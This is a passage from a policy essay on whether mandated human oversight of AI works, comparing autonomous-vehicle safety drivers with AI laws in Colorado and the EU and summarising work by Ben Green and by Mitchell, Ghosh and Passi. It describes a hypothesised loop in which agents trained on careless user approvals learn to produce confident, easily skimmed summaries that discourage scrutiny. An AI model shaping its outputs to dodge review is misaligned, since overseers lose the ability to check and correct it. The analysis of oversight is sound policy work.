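| Rules loosen before anyone shows that the system is safe enough | Colorado and the EU changed rules that had never applied | Supported |

The failure of the fourth expectation matters most. In New York and Washington, the need for a legislative vote seemed to protect the driver. In AI law, legislatures loosened the rules themselves. The British Parliament, the Colorado General Assembly and the EU's institutions all faced businesses that wanted change, but none faced a workforce as determined as New York's drivers. Requiring a legislative vote probably does little to protect a rule unless people are already defending it.

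The evidence that organised defenders help these rules survive is weaker than it looks, because it rests mainly on SB 1120 and the laws copied from it. SB 1120 is also cheap for insurers to follow and less than two years old. A better test will come if AI becomes good enough at reviewing claims that insurers would save a lot by dismissing the clinicians.

### Do mandated overseers catch mistakes?

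A rule can last for decades without the human doing any good. Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, made this case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, first circulated in 2021. He compared 41 policies with research on how people work with algorithms. People often accept bad advice from a system, and when they override it, they often pick the wrong cases. He concluded that most people cannot do the job these policies give them.

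Green also argued that such policies do harm because they reassure the public about algorithms that agencies perhaps should not use at all, and shift blame from those who chose the system to the person operating it. The Tempe crash fits this pattern, since prosecutors charged the driver and not Uber.

Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm in the first place, produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and submit both to public review. He does not propose simply removing the human. The distinction matters because a company can use half of the argument, that people supervise machines badly, to justify removing the human, as Google did in 2015.

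One reply to Green is that a better rule can produce a better overseer. Colorado's definition of human review tries this by requiring training, authority and attention to the evidence. But a law that forbids a reviewer to "default" to the system's output is hard to enforce, because a reviewer who agrees with the system 99 percent of the time may be lazy or may be using a good system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) similarly argues that traditional compliance tests do not suit Article 14's demand for effective oversight.

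Another reply is that human review has purposes besides catching errors. A person who has lost a job or a benefit may want someone to hear their side, explain the decision and answer for it. A reviewer can do this without making decisions more accurate on average. That is a good reason to keep a right of appeal, but it does not justify relying on the reviewer as the main safeguard against a faulty system.

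AI agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction, make the problem harder. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly ask for permission to continue. Users tire and start approving requests without looking at them. The irony of automation also applies, because users get less practice at the underlying task.

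Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train the agent on it, careless approvals teach the agent to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, which encourage more careless approvals. The Uber case had no such loop, because the safety driver's inattention did not make the software more distracting. The loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential risk and have not measured it.

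They answer three objections:

- People will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while they are happening.
- Better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but tired users rarely read explanations, and an explanation can itself be wrong.
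- Better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on users' preferences may reward outputs that discourage scrutiny.

The second reply is the most convincing, because it matches what happened with safety drivers, who could see everything they needed through the windscreen. The first is weaker, because much of the evidence for lasting harm to people's thinking comes from self-reports and early studies, and people may still develop better habits for supervising agents.

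Their most useful proposal for regulators is to plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the overseer catches. If a reviewer caught 60 of 100 planted errors, the true detection rate would probably be between about 50 and 70 percent. Running a hundred such tests is far more practical than waiting for a hundred real failures. But reviewers might learn to recognise planted errors, and an employer could use the results to monitor staff for other purposes, a risk Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge.

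### Where the comparison with vehicles breaks down

Crashes produce insurance claims and police reports, so researchers could compare Waymo's crash rate with human drivers'. Many errors by other AI systems go unrecorded. A lender sees whether the borrowers it accepted repay their loans, but never learns whether those it rejected would have. A job applicant seldom finds out that software misread an application. This makes it hard to write a staged permit for such systems, because nobody can easily tell when the evidence is good enough to remove the human reviewer.

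Staffing rules for vehicles can also require one driver per car or one remote officer per three taxis, and an inspector can count them. Software has no such obvious unit. Suppose a company makes 10,000 automated decisions a day and the law requires a human to review each one. At five minutes per decision, the company needs about 104 people working eight-hour days. At the 1.2 seconds that ProPublica reported for Cigna, one person could finish in 3 hours and 20 minutes. In either case, the company could say that a human had reviewed every decision, so a company under pressure to cut costs can shorten the reviews without lobbying for repeal.

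For agents, it is unclear even what to count. A person might approve every action, every finished task or only payments above a certain amount. A law that required approval of every action would probably produce the fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. If it required approval of finished tasks instead, the review might come too late to stop an agent from deleting a database.

General-purpose AI systems also change faster than cars and do more kinds of work. California's 500,000 test miles are useful because a truck keeps doing much the same job on much the same roads. A developer can replace the model behind an AI agent within months, and users can give the agent tasks that nobody tested. Its overseer may have to relearn its weak points after each major update. A regulator who had allowed the agent to run without an overseer, based on the old version's record, would have to decide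 whether that record still applied.
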